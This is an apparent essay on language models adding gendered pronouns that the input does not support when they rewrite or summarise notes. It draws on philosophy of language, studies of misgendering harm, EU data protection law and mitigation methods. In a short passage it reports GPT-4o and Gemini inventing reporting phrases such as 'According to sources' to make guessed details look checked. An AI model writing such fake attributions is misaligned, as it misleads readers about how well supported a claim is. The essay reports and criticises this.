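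Gendered words increased in all eight tests, while neutral words increased in only one of four. You and colleagues acknowledge that their method may select neurons that aren't exclusive to one category, especially for neutral wording. This makes sense, since *they* and *person* have many uses besides avoiding gender.

The prompts specified which form to write, so the results don't show that these neurons cause a model to add *she* when nobody has mentioned gender. A more direct test would be to switch off the masculine and feminine neurons while a model makes the plumber's note friendlier.

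## Whether a likely guess is still a mistake

Most nurses are women, so a model that adds *she* to a note about a nurse will usually be right. That makes the added pronoun seem harmless. The argument that it is still a mistake has three premises:

1. A faithful rewrite adds no fact about a person that the input doesn't support.
2. *He* and *she* convey a fact about a person's gender.
3. An input without a gender cue doesn't support that fact.

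A rewrite that adds *he* or *she* to such an input is therefore unfaithful, whether or not the guess is correct. A model that changes "the plumber" to "the 40-year-old plumber" has made up an age, even if the plumber is 40. But there are reasonable objections to every premise.

### Rewrites that invent things on purpose

Objecting to the pronoun *her* but not to the "Accommodation Inspector General" is fair, because readers can recognise only the title as a joke. This holds even though someone who asks for a funnier note is asking the model to make things up.

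A rewrite may therefore add what the instruction asks for, as long as readers can tell that it is invented. A short story based on the note could make the social worker a woman, because readers of fiction don't take such details as facts about a real person. But a humorous message to the family is still about the real social worker. Kotek and colleagues applied the same list of disallowed changes to the humorous and the journalistic rewrites.

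A request for a journalistic style gives even less licence to invent, yet the models added signs of reporting when their only source was the note. GPT-4o put "According to sources" before its claim that "she has meticulously managed all details", and Gemini described a break-up as "reportedly initiated by his partner, Emma". Such phrases suggest that somebody has checked the story, so they make a guessed pronoun look better supported than it is.

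### What *he* and *she* convey

A defender of the guess could say that the pronoun is only a convention. English prose needs some pronoun, and on this view readers learn no more about a plumber from *he* than they learn about a table from the feminine gender of the French word *table*.

Most linguists would disagree. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg, in *Pronouns and Gender*, compare gendered pronouns to the verb in "Sam stopped smoking". A speaker who says this asserts that Sam no longer smokes and presupposes, or takes for granted, that Sam used to. The presupposition remains when the sentence becomes a denial ("Sam did not stop smoking") or a question ("Did Sam stop smoking?"). Similarly, "Sam does not respect her" and "Does Sam respect her?" still indicate that the other person is a woman or girl, just as "Sam respects her" does.

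"The plumber said he would be back" therefore doesn't assert that the plumber is a man. It presents this as already known, but a reader who didn't know it will still learn it. In *Pronoun Problems*, Byrne (2023) gives the example of a police officer who radios "She is in the field" to a dispatcher who doesn't know the suspect's sex. The dispatcher learns the suspect's sex as well as her location. The reader of a rewrite is in the dispatcher's position, but the model, unlike the officer, can't see the person and has only the note.

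Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg call the presupposition account "very rough" because pronouns don't always behave like *stopped*. In a class of men and women, "Every student in the class voted for himself" is acceptable and doesn't imply that all the students are men. Pronouns also differ from *stopped* in reports of what people think. "Bill thought that Sam stopped smoking" indicates that Bill believes Sam used to smoke, whereas "Bill thought that she was a linguist" still seems to commit the speaker to the person's gender.

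Byrne uses an alternative account for such cases, conventional implicature, in which the commitment is part of the word's meaning but not part of what the speaker asserts. For example, "The farmer said that Dr. Ampleforth is at the door" commits the speaker, as well as the farmer, to Ampleforth being a doctor. If a model writes "Jenny said that she would handle it" in a meeting summary, and "she" refers to a colleague, readers may assume that the pronoun came from Jenny, who knows the colleague, when in fact the model added it.

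Byrne argues that the pronoun conveys the person's sex, while Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg defend a view that puts gender first. The objection fails either way, because neither was in the note about the plumber. The exceptions don't support the objection either, since they involve phrases such as *every student*, and notes are mostly about particular people. Byrne also doubts that *he* was ever neutral. If it were, "If either of your parents were alive he would be horrified" should sound normal.

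Kukla and Lance (2023) argue in *Telling Gender* that calling somebody a man, or *he*, is more like making a bet or calling someone a friend than making a factual claim, because it places the person under social expectations about things like clothes, voice and work. They would judge such a remark by whether the speaker had the authority to make it and whether its effects are ethical.

If they are right, "adds no fact" is too narrow a test. But the guess fails their test too. The note about the social worker left open which expectations applied, and a user who asks for a joke is hardly authorizing the model to decide.

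### Names and jobs as evidence

The objection to the third premise is harder to answer, because a name or a job is evidence of gender. Good summaries also draw inferences. If a message says somebody's plane landed in Rome at noon, a summary can say they reached Italy.

However, the evidence from a name or a job usually supports only "probably a woman", and *she* leaves out the "probably". People make the same mistake. Srinivasan (2020), in *He, She, One, They, Ho, Hus, Hum, Ita*, describes an editor at the London Review of Books who used to call her *he* because "in his mind only men were philosophers". She heard about it only from others. Most academic philosophers are men, so the guess wasn't foolish, but it was wrong.

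Someone who reads "Leslie" in the original and guesses a gender knows they are guessing, but someone who reads *she* in the rewrite doesn't know that the model guessed. This makes correct pronouns less trustworthy too. Suppose there are 1,000 notes about people who share a name, 800 about women and 200 about men. Half the notes in each group use the correct pronoun, and the other half use no gendered pronoun, so 400 notes use *she*, all correctly. A model then rewrites every note, keeping the existing pronouns and adding *she* where there was none. Now 900 rewrites use *she*, and 100 of them are wrong. A reader who sees only the rewrites can't tell those 100 from the 400 in which the original writer used *she*.

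The objection holds when the evidence is close to certain, as it is for *he* after *husband*. Names and occupations are rarely that conclusive, and even the best possible guess from a name can be wrong for many people.

### A joke, a reference letter and a medical record

An unfaithful pronoun may still do little damage. How much it matters depends on what people will use the text for. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct gendered pronoun compared with neutral wording, *c* the cost of a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the guess is right. Guessing is worthwhile only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

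p > c / (b + c)

The table uses invented costs to show how quickly the required probability rises.

| Text | Cost of a wrong pronoun, compared with the benefit of a right one | Guess must be right more than |
|---|---|---|
| Private joke | equal | 50% of the time |
| Email to a colleague | 9 times as large | 90% of the time |
| Reference letter or medical record | 99 times as large | 99% of the time |

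If neutral wording reads just as well, *b* is zero and no guess short of certainty is worthwhile.

The people reading a private joke may have met the social worker, and would then notice a wrong pronoun at once. The person who asked for the joke can also correct the pronoun before sending it.

The reader of a reference letter has usually never met the candidate and relies on the referee's knowledge. A wrong pronoun could suggest that the referee has confused two people or hardly knows the candidate. Even a correct guess can do harm if the candidate had chosen not to mention gender. Scientific American's *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns* mentions audit studies in which identifying a job candidate as a woman put her at a stark disadvantage.

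Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, cite research showing that women with chest pain are less likely than men with similar symptoms to get a cardiology referral or appropriate medication. A wrong pronoun in a medical record could therefore affect how a clinician who has never seen the patient reads it, although many records also have a separate field for sex that would expose the error. Liu and colleagues' own experiment assigned genders to models playing doctors, so it provides no direct evidence about pronouns for patients.

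Some AI-drafted notes contain wrong pronouns. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments from doctors at a large US hospital system who used AI note-taking software. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used one product, Abridge, in 50,123 appointments, and 55 of them left 467 written comments. The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the other 390 by topic. Of these, 61 were about wording and references to patients, including complaints about misspelled names and incorrect pronouns.

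That is one comment for about every 820 appointments, and only some of the 61 were about pronouns. It isn't an error rate, because most of the doctors never commented, one left 151 comments, and a doctor who corrects a pronoun may not report it. In a separate survey of 279 doctors, most of whom used other products, the complaints also included misgendering and confused names. Neither source shows how often the software guessed a gender and how often it contradicted something said in the appointment.

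### An argument against *he* and *she* for everyone

The faithfulness argument objects only to pronouns that the input doesn't support. *He/She/They/Ze* (Dembroff and Wodak, 2018) goes much further. It argues for a duty not to use *he* or *she* for people who identify as neither men nor women, then gives three reasons for a broader duty not to use gender-specific pronouns for anyone.

The first is fairness. If men and women keep their own pronouns, everyone else must either share one pronoun or have a separate one for each identity. Sharing one treats their identities as less important. If each identity had its own, nobody could learn them all, so people would constantly get them wrong.

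Their second reason is privacy. In one of their examples, John mentions a holiday with "their partner", and a colleague asks, "Oh, is she looking forward to the sun?" John must now either reveal that he is gay or let the colleague believe something false. A model can create the same problem, as Gemini did with "his partner, Emma". If the writer is a woman, she has to correct the text or send out a false account of her relationship. Unlike John, she can make the correction in private, but only if she notices the word.

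Dembroff and Wodak's last reason is that gendered pronouns imply that gender is always relevant. Saying "She won the Booker Prize twice" about the novelist Hilary Mantel brings in her gender when the subject is her writing. They ask readers to imagine a language with one pronoun for thin people and another for fat people. Most of us would find that objectionable, and they see no good reason to treat gender differently.

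A model that followed this argument would replace *he* with *they* even when the writer had used *he*. That would be degendering, which the faithfulness argument doesn't support. Dembroff and Wodak themselves accept exceptions. While most people are still called *he* or *she*, calling a transgender woman *they* can imply that she isn't really a woman.

In *Gender Affirmation and Loving Attention*, Hernandez agrees that misgendering is wrong but denies that there is a duty to drop gendered pronouns. Using the right pronoun for a transgender person can express recognition that society often withholds, and can challenge the belief that gender depends on anatomy. Dembroff and Wodak's privacy argument does not cover every case, because calling a friend *she* reveals nothing if everyone already knows her gender. Hernandez concludes that we should use neutral pronouns by default for people we do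 not know.

Byrne's reply is more sceptical. Removing *he* and *she* would not keep John's secret for long, since someone could still offer the couple a breast pump when they have a baby. The change is also unlikely. Sweden added a neutral pronoun, *hen*, to its official dictionary in 2015, but in 2019 Swedish newspapers still used the gendered pronouns about 122 times as often as *hen*.

This dispute doesn't need to be settled to choose the wording for the social worker. The model has no information about this person beyond the text, so Hernandez would recommend neutral wording, and so would Dembroff and Wodak.

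### The case for *he* and *she*

Neutral wording has drawbacks. Singular *they* can sound like a plural. The rapper Angel Haze, Dembroff and Wodak's example of someone who is neither a man nor a woman, complained to an interviewer that "I sound like four people". Some readers also reject it as ungrammatical. Byrne considers "Napoleon is drinking their whiskey" unacceptable, but allows *they* when the speaker knows little about the person, as in "I know nothing about Smith, except that they are a singer".

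The exception fits a model that has only a name. But readers of the rewrite may think the writer knows Smith and take *they* to mean that Smith is nonbinary. The neutral pronoun would then also convey something that the note didn't. Repeating the name or rewording the sentence avoids this, though the style suffers somewhat.

Some people also want their gender stated. The Scientific American article, whose writers include transgender researchers, says that many transgender people have fought to be recognized as women or men. It describes deliberately refusing to use gendered words as a further harm.

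In *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, Saguy, Williams and colleagues reply that the harm comes from treating people differently. They describe an airport officer who said "Thank you, sir" or "Thank you, ma'am" to every passenger except one gender-nonconforming person, who got only "Thank you". If the officer had said "Thank you" to everyone, nobody would have felt singled out. A model that keeps *he* for roofers but changes it to *they* for florists behaves rather like this officer.

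These are good reasons to keep a pronoun the writer supplied, but not to guess one, because people who want their gender stated want it stated correctly.

### Evidence of harm

Most of the evidence that misgendering hurts people is about misgendering by other people, not by software. The Scientific American article lists lower self-worth, anxiety, depression and a feeling of being watched among the effects of misgendering. In *Experiences of Transgender and Gender Expansive Physicians*, most participants said that misgendering was common at work, and described emotional trauma that sometimes made it harder to concentrate. One participant gave their name and pronouns at the start of every case, but about half of the senior staff kept getting them wrong. In *Risk factors to mental health challenges among the LGBTI+ community in Gaborone*, an interview study from Botswana, some participants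 linked misgendering to their mental health problems.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how people experience misgendering, but they can't measure how much of someone's distress it caused. They also describe repeated mistakes by colleagues, relatives and health workers, often after a correction. A single wrong *he* in a summary may hurt much less. A work tool that makes the same mistake in every summary would be closer to what the interviews describe.

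The evidence on burnout is even less direct. *The Impact of Organizational Climate Toward Sexual Minority Workers on Burnout* cites evidence that discriminatory and invalidating experiences seem to contribute to exhaustion. But the paper is about how workplaces treat gay, lesbian and bisexual employees, not about pronouns or software, so it can't show that wrong pronouns in AI-written text cause burnout.

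Hossain and colleagues asked about AI-generated content in a survey of 33 adults in the United States whose gender did not match the sex recorded at birth, or who had changed the gendered words they use for themselves. About a quarter, or roughly eight people, had experienced misgendering in AI-generated content. About two-thirds wanted such misgendering to be corrected automatically, compared with half for social media posts. The researchers recruited partly through organisations for queer and nonbinary scientists, so these shares may not apply to other groups. The survey did not measure how misgendering affected people's wellbeing.

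### Many small guesses

Even if each wrong pronoun does little harm, many guesses in the same direction can distort what readers see. Suppose 1,000 notes are about engineers, 20% of whom are women, and half of the notes about each gender use the correct pronoun while the rest use no gendered pronoun. Readers see 100 engineers called *she* and 400 called *he*, so 20% of those whose gender they learn are women. A model then adds *he* to the other 500 notes. Each guess has an 80% chance of being right, but readers now see 100 women and 900 men, so the apparent share of women has fallen to 10%.

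It is less certain that this would change what readers believe. Dembroff and Wodak cite research in which children who often heard gender labels developed stronger stereotypes. They also cite studies that found links between how much a language marks gender and how its speakers think about gender, but acknowledge that the evidence is "not conclusive". Turkish has no gendered pronouns, but they do not suggest that Turkey is free of sexism. The Scientific American article makes the same point about Bangla. Saguy and colleagues draw firmer conclusions from the research, but accept that social and cultural differences between countries make it hard to isolate the effect of language.

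None of this research tested rewrites. Researchers could do so by giving one group of people notes about engineers with neutral wording and another group the same notes with *he* added, then asking both groups to estimate how many engineers are women. Summaries would be a good place to start, since AI Forensics has already found stereotyped guesses in those written by Apple's software.

### Accuracy in data protection law

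Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people the right to demand a correction. In *Deldits* (March 2025), the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to a record of someone's gender. Hungary had registered a refugee as female, although he identified as a man, and refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that the authority had to correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity and could not require surgery as proof.

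No court or regulator appears to have applied the duty to a pronoun that a language model generated. A wrong *she* in a stored reference letter looks like inaccurate personal data, because it is information about an identifiable person. But *Deldits* was about an official entry in a public register, and accuracy under the regulation depends on the purpose of the data, so a court might judge a pronoun in a casual email differently. The regulation also exempts purely personal activities, so someone who shares a joke about the social worker with family has no such duty.

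The duty of accuracy is also narrower than faithfulness, because a correct guess is accurate even if the input didn't support it. The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI is closer to the faithfulness argument, because it advises organisations to mark statistical inferences about people as guesses, so that nobody mistakes them for facts. A database can easily do this in a separate column, but a pronoun in a letter has no such label.

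## Ways to prevent added gender, and what they cost

The simplest way to stop a model from guessing a person's gender is to tell it not to. A user could ask it to keep the gendered words already in the text and, for people the text doesn't describe with such words, to repeat the noun, reword the sentence or use *they*. A company can put the same request in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The company can also train the model differently, correct the output afterwards or let the user choose the wording.

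### Instructions in the prompt

Sitaram and colleagues tested such instructions on their summaries of invented meetings. They wrote guidelines for 42 languages and dialects, because many of these have no equivalent of *they*, the usual solution in English. They consulted native speakers on the wording.

GPT-4o wrote the meeting transcripts, then checked whether each one had the topic and the participants' genders the researchers had asked for. If a transcript failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback on the mistake. Native speakers corrected the results, paying special attention to the participant whose gender was supposed to stay unspecified. This gave 20 transcripts per language.

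GPT-4o summarised each transcript once with a basic prompt and once with the guidelines for that language added. For a subset of the languages, three native speakers per language judged the summaries. With the guidelines, the average share of summaries that assumed a gender the transcript hadn't given fell from 70% to 24%, and the average share that contradicted a stated gender fell from 26% to 14%. The guidelines didn't reduce the quality of the summaries, which rose slightly in 65% of the languages, from 1.7 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 2.

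The starting rate of 70% may not apply to ordinary meetings, because the invented meetings deliberately left a participant's gender open. Even with the guidelines, almost a quarter of the summaries assumed a gender, so an instruction alone does not reliably prevent the problem.

The guidelines reduced assumptions in 96% of the languages but reduced mistakes in only 54% of them. An instruction not to guess directly addresses assumptions, but to avoid mistakes the model must keep track of the information in the transcript about each participant. In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, the judges found slightly more mistakes with the guidelines than without them. These increases may be due to chance, because with 20 summaries per language, one more faulty summary raises the rate by five percentage points.

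GPT-4o also judged the summaries, and it reported fewer mistakes in all four of those languages. Its agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.42 for assumptions, 0.14 for mistakes and 0.03 for quality. The human judges' agreement with each other averaged 0.75. When GPT-4o compared the quality of two summaries, its preference depended on which came first. A developer who tested the guidelines only with GPT-4o would have missed the cases where they seemed to do harm.

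These averages cover many languages, so they don't show how well guidelines work in English. English should be one of the easier cases, because a model can call anybody *they* without changing the nouns and adjectives around it. Sitaram and colleagues recommend giving a model only the guidelines for the language in use and testing them in each application, since the guidelines could also increase misgendering.

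Guidelines are also of little use to a model that can't follow them. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) studied Polish, in which masculine nouns usually refer to people of either gender. They asked open models to revise texts so that these nouns no longer stood for everybody, mostly by naming women and men separately. A long system prompt explained which expressions to avoid, what to use instead and how to make the other words agree grammatically. They then compared the words each model introduced with those in versions written by people. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters.

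| Version of Bielik-11B | No guidelines | Guidelines in Polish | Guidelines in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Trained on examples | 68.7 | 41.2 | 59.0 |

Training on about 23,500 texts with human revisions helped far more than the guidelines did, and the trained model did worse with guidelines than without. The released version scored so low partly because it reworded many things without being asked. With the English guidelines, it introduced 15% of the required words, up from less than 1%, but fewer than 2% of all the words it introduced were correct. The task differs from English rewriting because the models had to add feminine forms, not avoid adding a gender. Still, the results suggest that instructions which help GPT-4o may not help a small model on a phone.

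### Programs that make a text neutral

Before chat models could follow such instructions, researchers built separate programs to replace *he* and *she* with *they*. Such a program can be trained on pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, but no large collection of pairs existed, so Sun and colleagues made one in 2021. From 100 million Wikipedia sentences, they kept the 15 million that contained masculine or feminine pronouns but not both. A rule-based program replaced the pronouns and adjusted the verbs. Where *her* could become either *their* or *them*, it produced both versions and kept the one to which the language model GPT-2 assigned a higher probability.

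The researchers then trained a small translation model to turn the original sentences into the neutral ones. In 30% of its training pairs, the two sentences were identical and contained nothing to neutralise, which taught the model to leave such sentences unchanged.

They measured the results by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct version. The unedited test sentences had a rate of 12.4%, because about one word in eight needed to change. The rules reduced this to 0.63% and the trained model to 0.99%. At 0.99%, a note of 66 words, the average length in *ProText*, would contain at least one error about half the time. But nearly half of the model's mistakes involved things like spaces, emojis and symbols, not pronouns or verbs. The model also handled some verbs that the rules missed, such as *dances* in the sentence about singing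 in the shower. Both methods made more mistakes in sentences about women, and the rules sometimes chose the wrong replacement for *her*.

*NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) used a program that repaired verbs with a grammar checker. The checker turned "He's worked" into "They are worked" because *'s* can mean either *is* or *has*, and it made unrelated corrections such as changing *cause* to *because*. The researchers used the program to make almost 2.3 million Reddit sentences gender-neutral, then trained a model on the results. The model made fewer mistakes than the program, probably because the program's mistakes were too rare and irregular to learn.

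Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, worked in the opposite direction, collecting sentences that people had written in neutral language and using a program to make them gendered. Any errors the program made were then in the model's training input, not in the text it learned to produce. For German, they replaced the rule-based program with automatic translation into English and back. About 90% of the inclusive German forms came back as masculine ones, so the translation system's bias supplied the gendered half of the training pairs.

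The table shows word error rates before and after each system's changes. The test sentences differ, so small differences between systems mean little.

| System | Test sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, rules | English, mixed sources | 12.4% | 0.63% |
| Sun and colleagues, trained model | English, mixed sources | 12.4% | 0.99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, rules | English, Reddit | 11.0% | 0.52% |
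| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, trained model | English, Reddit | 11.0% | 0.02% |
| Amrhein and colleagues, trained model | English, Reddit | 10.9% | 0.40% |
| Amrhein and colleagues, trained model | German, news | 20.6% | 13.2% |

In English, replacing the words is therefore a nearly solved problem. Deciding which words to replace is much harder, and these programs don't attempt it. They would change the florist's "his card" to "their card", even though the customer wrote *his*. Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that their program can't change one person's pronouns and leave another's alone. Sun and colleagues tried to exclude sentences about more than one person, and say that their model isn't suitable for text that hasn't been filtered this way.

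A current language model can make the same mistake if the instruction is too broad. For their study of neurons, You and colleagues used a prompt that changes *mother* to *parent* and names such as Mary to names such as Alex. That is useful for producing neutral test sentences, but in a message to Mary's family it would get her name wrong.

Replacing every gendered pronoun in a rewrite is safe when the original note contains no gender cue for anyone, because the model must then have added every *he* and *she*. The note about the social worker doesn't qualify, because it mentions a grandmother. For translations, *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* lists conditions under which a program can change all the pronouns without working out whom they refer to. The main one is likewise that nothing in the source or its context indicates anybody's gender.

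### Grammar checkers that corrected *they*

Some grammar checkers have treated singular *they* as an error. Grammarly, which makes writing software, gives two examples of such corrections in a blog post about its researchers' 2023 paper on the problem. One replaces a singular *they* with a masculine pronoun. The other implies that *they* is correct only as a plural.

The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few examples of singular *they*, so they created more. A program grouped the words that refer to the same person. In "We invited Jordan, and she said she would come", *Jordan* and both uses of *she* form one group. If the group referred to one person, the program changed the pronouns to *they* and adjusted the verbs. It left existing plural uses of *they* unchanged. This produced 63,000 new sentences. The researchers also made about 254,000 sentences by swapping masculine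 and feminine words.

Before this training, the systems' F-scores, which combine precision and recall, were 6% to 9% lower on test sentences with many uses of singular *they*. The researchers found no similar gap between masculine and feminine pronouns. When they trained one system, GECToR, on the new sentences, its gap shrank from about 5.9% to 1.4%.

This is a large improvement, but the F-score covers every kind of correction, so it doesn't show how often GECToR still changed *they* to *he*. The test sentences also came from the same procedure as the training sentences, although the researchers reviewed them by hand. The gap could be larger for singular *they* in ordinary writing. Grammarly describes the added data as only part of a solution and also uses hard-coded rules in its products.

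Developers could train a rewriting model in a similar way, using notes that leave a person's gender open, paired with rewrites that keep it open. They would also need notes that contain *he* or *she*, paired with rewrites that keep those pronouns. Otherwise, the model might learn to use *they* for everybody.

### Checking the output

Another approach is to let the model write freely, then compare each rewrite with its input and correct any gender the model added. Suppose the input is "The electrician talked to my sister about her fuse box, has ordered a part and wants to come back on Friday." The model rewrites it as "The electrician told my sister that he's ordered a part for her fuse box and wants to come back on Friday." The table shows how this check could work.

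| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Match the people | *The electrician* and *he* are one person, *my sister* and *her* another |
| List the gender cues in the input | *sister* and *her* for the sister, none for the electrician |
| Flag gendered words that have no cue | *he* |
| Replace them with the noun or *they* | *they*, because repeating "the electrician" would be clumsy |
| Repair the verbs | *'s* becomes *'ve*, and *wants* becomes *want* |

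The corrected sentence is "The electrician told my sister that they've ordered a part for her fuse box and want to come back on Friday." It is grammatical and adds no gender, but it sounds as if a whole firm had ordered the part, or as if the electrician and the sister had ordered it together.

A better correction would be "The electrician has ordered a part for my sister's fuse box, told her about it and wants to come back on Friday." It needs no pronoun for the electrician and no change to the verbs. A program that only substitutes words can't produce it, but a language model could if the check sent back the flagged sentence with a request to reword it. The check would then have to run again, in case the new sentence added something else.

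The check can fail at every step. If the model had written *she's ordered*, a program could take *she* to mean the sister, which English grammar allows, and find nothing to correct. A simpler program that only looked for pronouns in the output that were missing from the input would also miss the error, because the input already contained *her*. It would miss the social worker's *her* for the same reason.

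Cues can also be hard to find. If the only sign that the electrician is a man is in an earlier message, a check of the latest note alone would remove a correct *he*. Gendered nouns require a word list, and some have no natural replacement. A program can change *salesman* to *salesperson*, but many readers won't know *nibling*, the neutral word for *niece*.

These errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 1,000 rewrites use *he* or *she* for the main person, and the check catches 80% of the pronouns the model added but wrongly flags 10% of those the input supports.

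| Pronouns the model added | Pronouns the input supports | Added pronouns removed | Correct pronouns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 240 | 70 |
| 50 | 950 | 40 | 95 |

The check does much more good than harm with 300 added pronouns, but with 50 it removes more than twice as many correct pronouns as added ones. A developer whose model rarely adds gender would do better to have the check highlight doubtful words and let the user decide.

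### Several versions, a question or no suggestion

Some products avoid guessing by showing more than one answer. Google Translate used to turn the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" into a masculine English sentence (Johnson, 2018, *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*). Google changed it to show both a feminine and a masculine translation. Researchers later proposed adding a neutral one.

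This works well for a short sentence about one person. But with three options for each person, a sentence about two people has nine versions, and a sentence about three has 27. An example from the translation research is "She gave him her umbrella", where the source left both people's genders open. A rewriting tool could avoid the long list by showing one neutral text with a small menu for each person.

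The tool would still have to know which words may vary. A Turkish sentence translated as "He asked his sister if she would visit" may use a word that just means *sibling*. Then *sister* and *she* are guesses, and there are nine possible versions. If the Turkish specifies a female sibling, only the gender of the person asking is open, and there are three. Likewise, a tool that rewrites text should show the menu for "my sibling" but not for "my sister".

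The model can ask the user for the person's gender once and use the answer for every later mention. The user who wrote the note about the social worker had probably met them and could answer at once. But a question about gender is an odd response to a request for a joke, and the user may not know the answer or want to give it. It makes sense to ask only when neutral wording would be awkward, and to offer "leave it open" as an answer. Asking doesn't work for automatic notification summaries, which are meant to require nothing from the reader.

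Google chose a stricter solution for Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. In January 2018, a company researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the software suggested "Do you want to meet him?" According to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none was free of bias or worth the effort. The team therefore blocked all gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Mashable quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company did this before the feature launched in May 2018.

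The ban made Smart Compose only slightly less useful, since it affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which the feature would have suggested something, and users could still type *him* or *her* themselves. Google applied the same policy to Smart Reply, which offers short answers to messages, and LinkedIn avoided gendered pronouns in a similar feature. But a ban on pronouns doesn't cover gendered nouns. At the time, keyboards from Google and Apple still suggested *policeman* after "police" and *salesman* after "sales".

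A rewriting tool has to produce text, but its software could set the probability of *he* and *she* to zero while the model writes. In the invented example of the plumber's note, *He* and *She* together had a 37% chance of starting the next sentence. Blocking them would raise the chance of repeating "The plumber" from 30% to 48%, and that of *They* from 15% to 24%. As with the neutralising programs, this is safe only if the input contains no gender cue for anybody. In a note about a husband, for example, the software would block the *he* that the writer had used.

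Summarisers can also avoid adding a gender by copying sentences from the original text. Global News reports that Agolo, a New York startup, could not reliably tell which pronoun belonged to which name in some business documents, so its software included several of the original sentences in the summary to give readers more context. Agolo's chief technology officer considered a longer summary better than one with missing details. A copied pronoun may still become unclear if the summary leaves out the sentence before it.

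### What neutral wording costs

The most serious drawback is the loss of gender that the writer did state. The meeting experiment could easily have missed this. A summary that called every participant *they* would contain no assumptions, and the judge counted a conflicting gender as a mistake but not a missing one. The quality score did not fall, but it was designed to ignore all forms of misgendering, so it does not show how many women and men the summaries called *they* because of the guidelines.

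A more precise instruction should reduce this loss. Unlike "use gender-neutral language", the instruction "don't add a gender that the text doesn't state" doesn't require a model to remove *he* from the note about the florist. Researchers could test the difference by running both instructions on notes with and without gender cues and counting added and removed pronouns separately. An instruction that reduced gendering from 30% to 5% but removed half of the writers' own pronouns would be a poor choice.

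Singular *they* can also make a sentence less clear. If a program makes both people's pronouns neutral, "She gave him her umbrella" becomes "They gave them their umbrella", and readers can no longer tell whose umbrella it was or how many people were involved. This loss of clarity doesn't justify guessing, because *he* and *she* distinguish two people only if one is a man and the other a woman. "She gave her her umbrella" is just as confusing. If the input didn't state either person's gender, a model that wrote *she* and *him* would be guessing both genders to make the sentence clearer.

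In English, a model can usually avoid adding gender by using names or nouns instead of pronouns, as in "Leslie lent Amari an umbrella." This may make the text slightly repetitive or formal, which matters more in a humorous message than in meeting minutes.

Keeping a text gender-neutral is harder in languages that mark gender on many words. To make the English sentence "The policemen search for a capable leader" neutral, a writer only has to change *policemen*. In German, one inclusive version of "Die Polizisten suchen einen fähigen Leiter" changes four words: "Die Polizist\*innen suchen eine\*n fähige\*n Leiter\*in". Polish writers can use *osoba* (*person*) for anybody, but the word is grammatically feminine, and the words around it have to agree.

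Piergentili, in a doctoral thesis on inclusive translation, distinguishes conservative methods, which use established neutral expressions, from innovative ones, which represent nonbinary people explicitly. Established expressions are less likely to distract readers but aren't available for every sentence. New forms can meet resistance. Sitaram and colleagues mention that some Swedish media banned the neutral pronoun *hen* in 2012, and that the Royal Spanish Academy argued in 2020 that using the masculine for mixed groups loses no information about the people in them. The researchers conclude that developers should work out the wording with the people who will read it. But only 2% of their own participants were nonbinary, so their guidelines may reflect other speakers' preferences better than those of the people misgendering affects most.

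Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 German speakers, including 82 nonbinary people, whether errors in inclusive wording are worse than no inclusive wording. Participants rated how fair six paragraphs were to all genders, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original texts averaged 1.79, the model's imperfect versions 2.93 and versions written by a person 3.98. Separately, 68% disagreed that they would prefer an error-free text without inclusive wording to an inclusive text with errors.

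The researchers recruited participants through groups that oppose gender discrimination, so the result doesn't represent German speakers in general. The researchers reply that anyone who dislikes inclusive wording can leave such a tool switched off. Writers can do that with a program they choose to run, but people reading an automatic summary usually can't.
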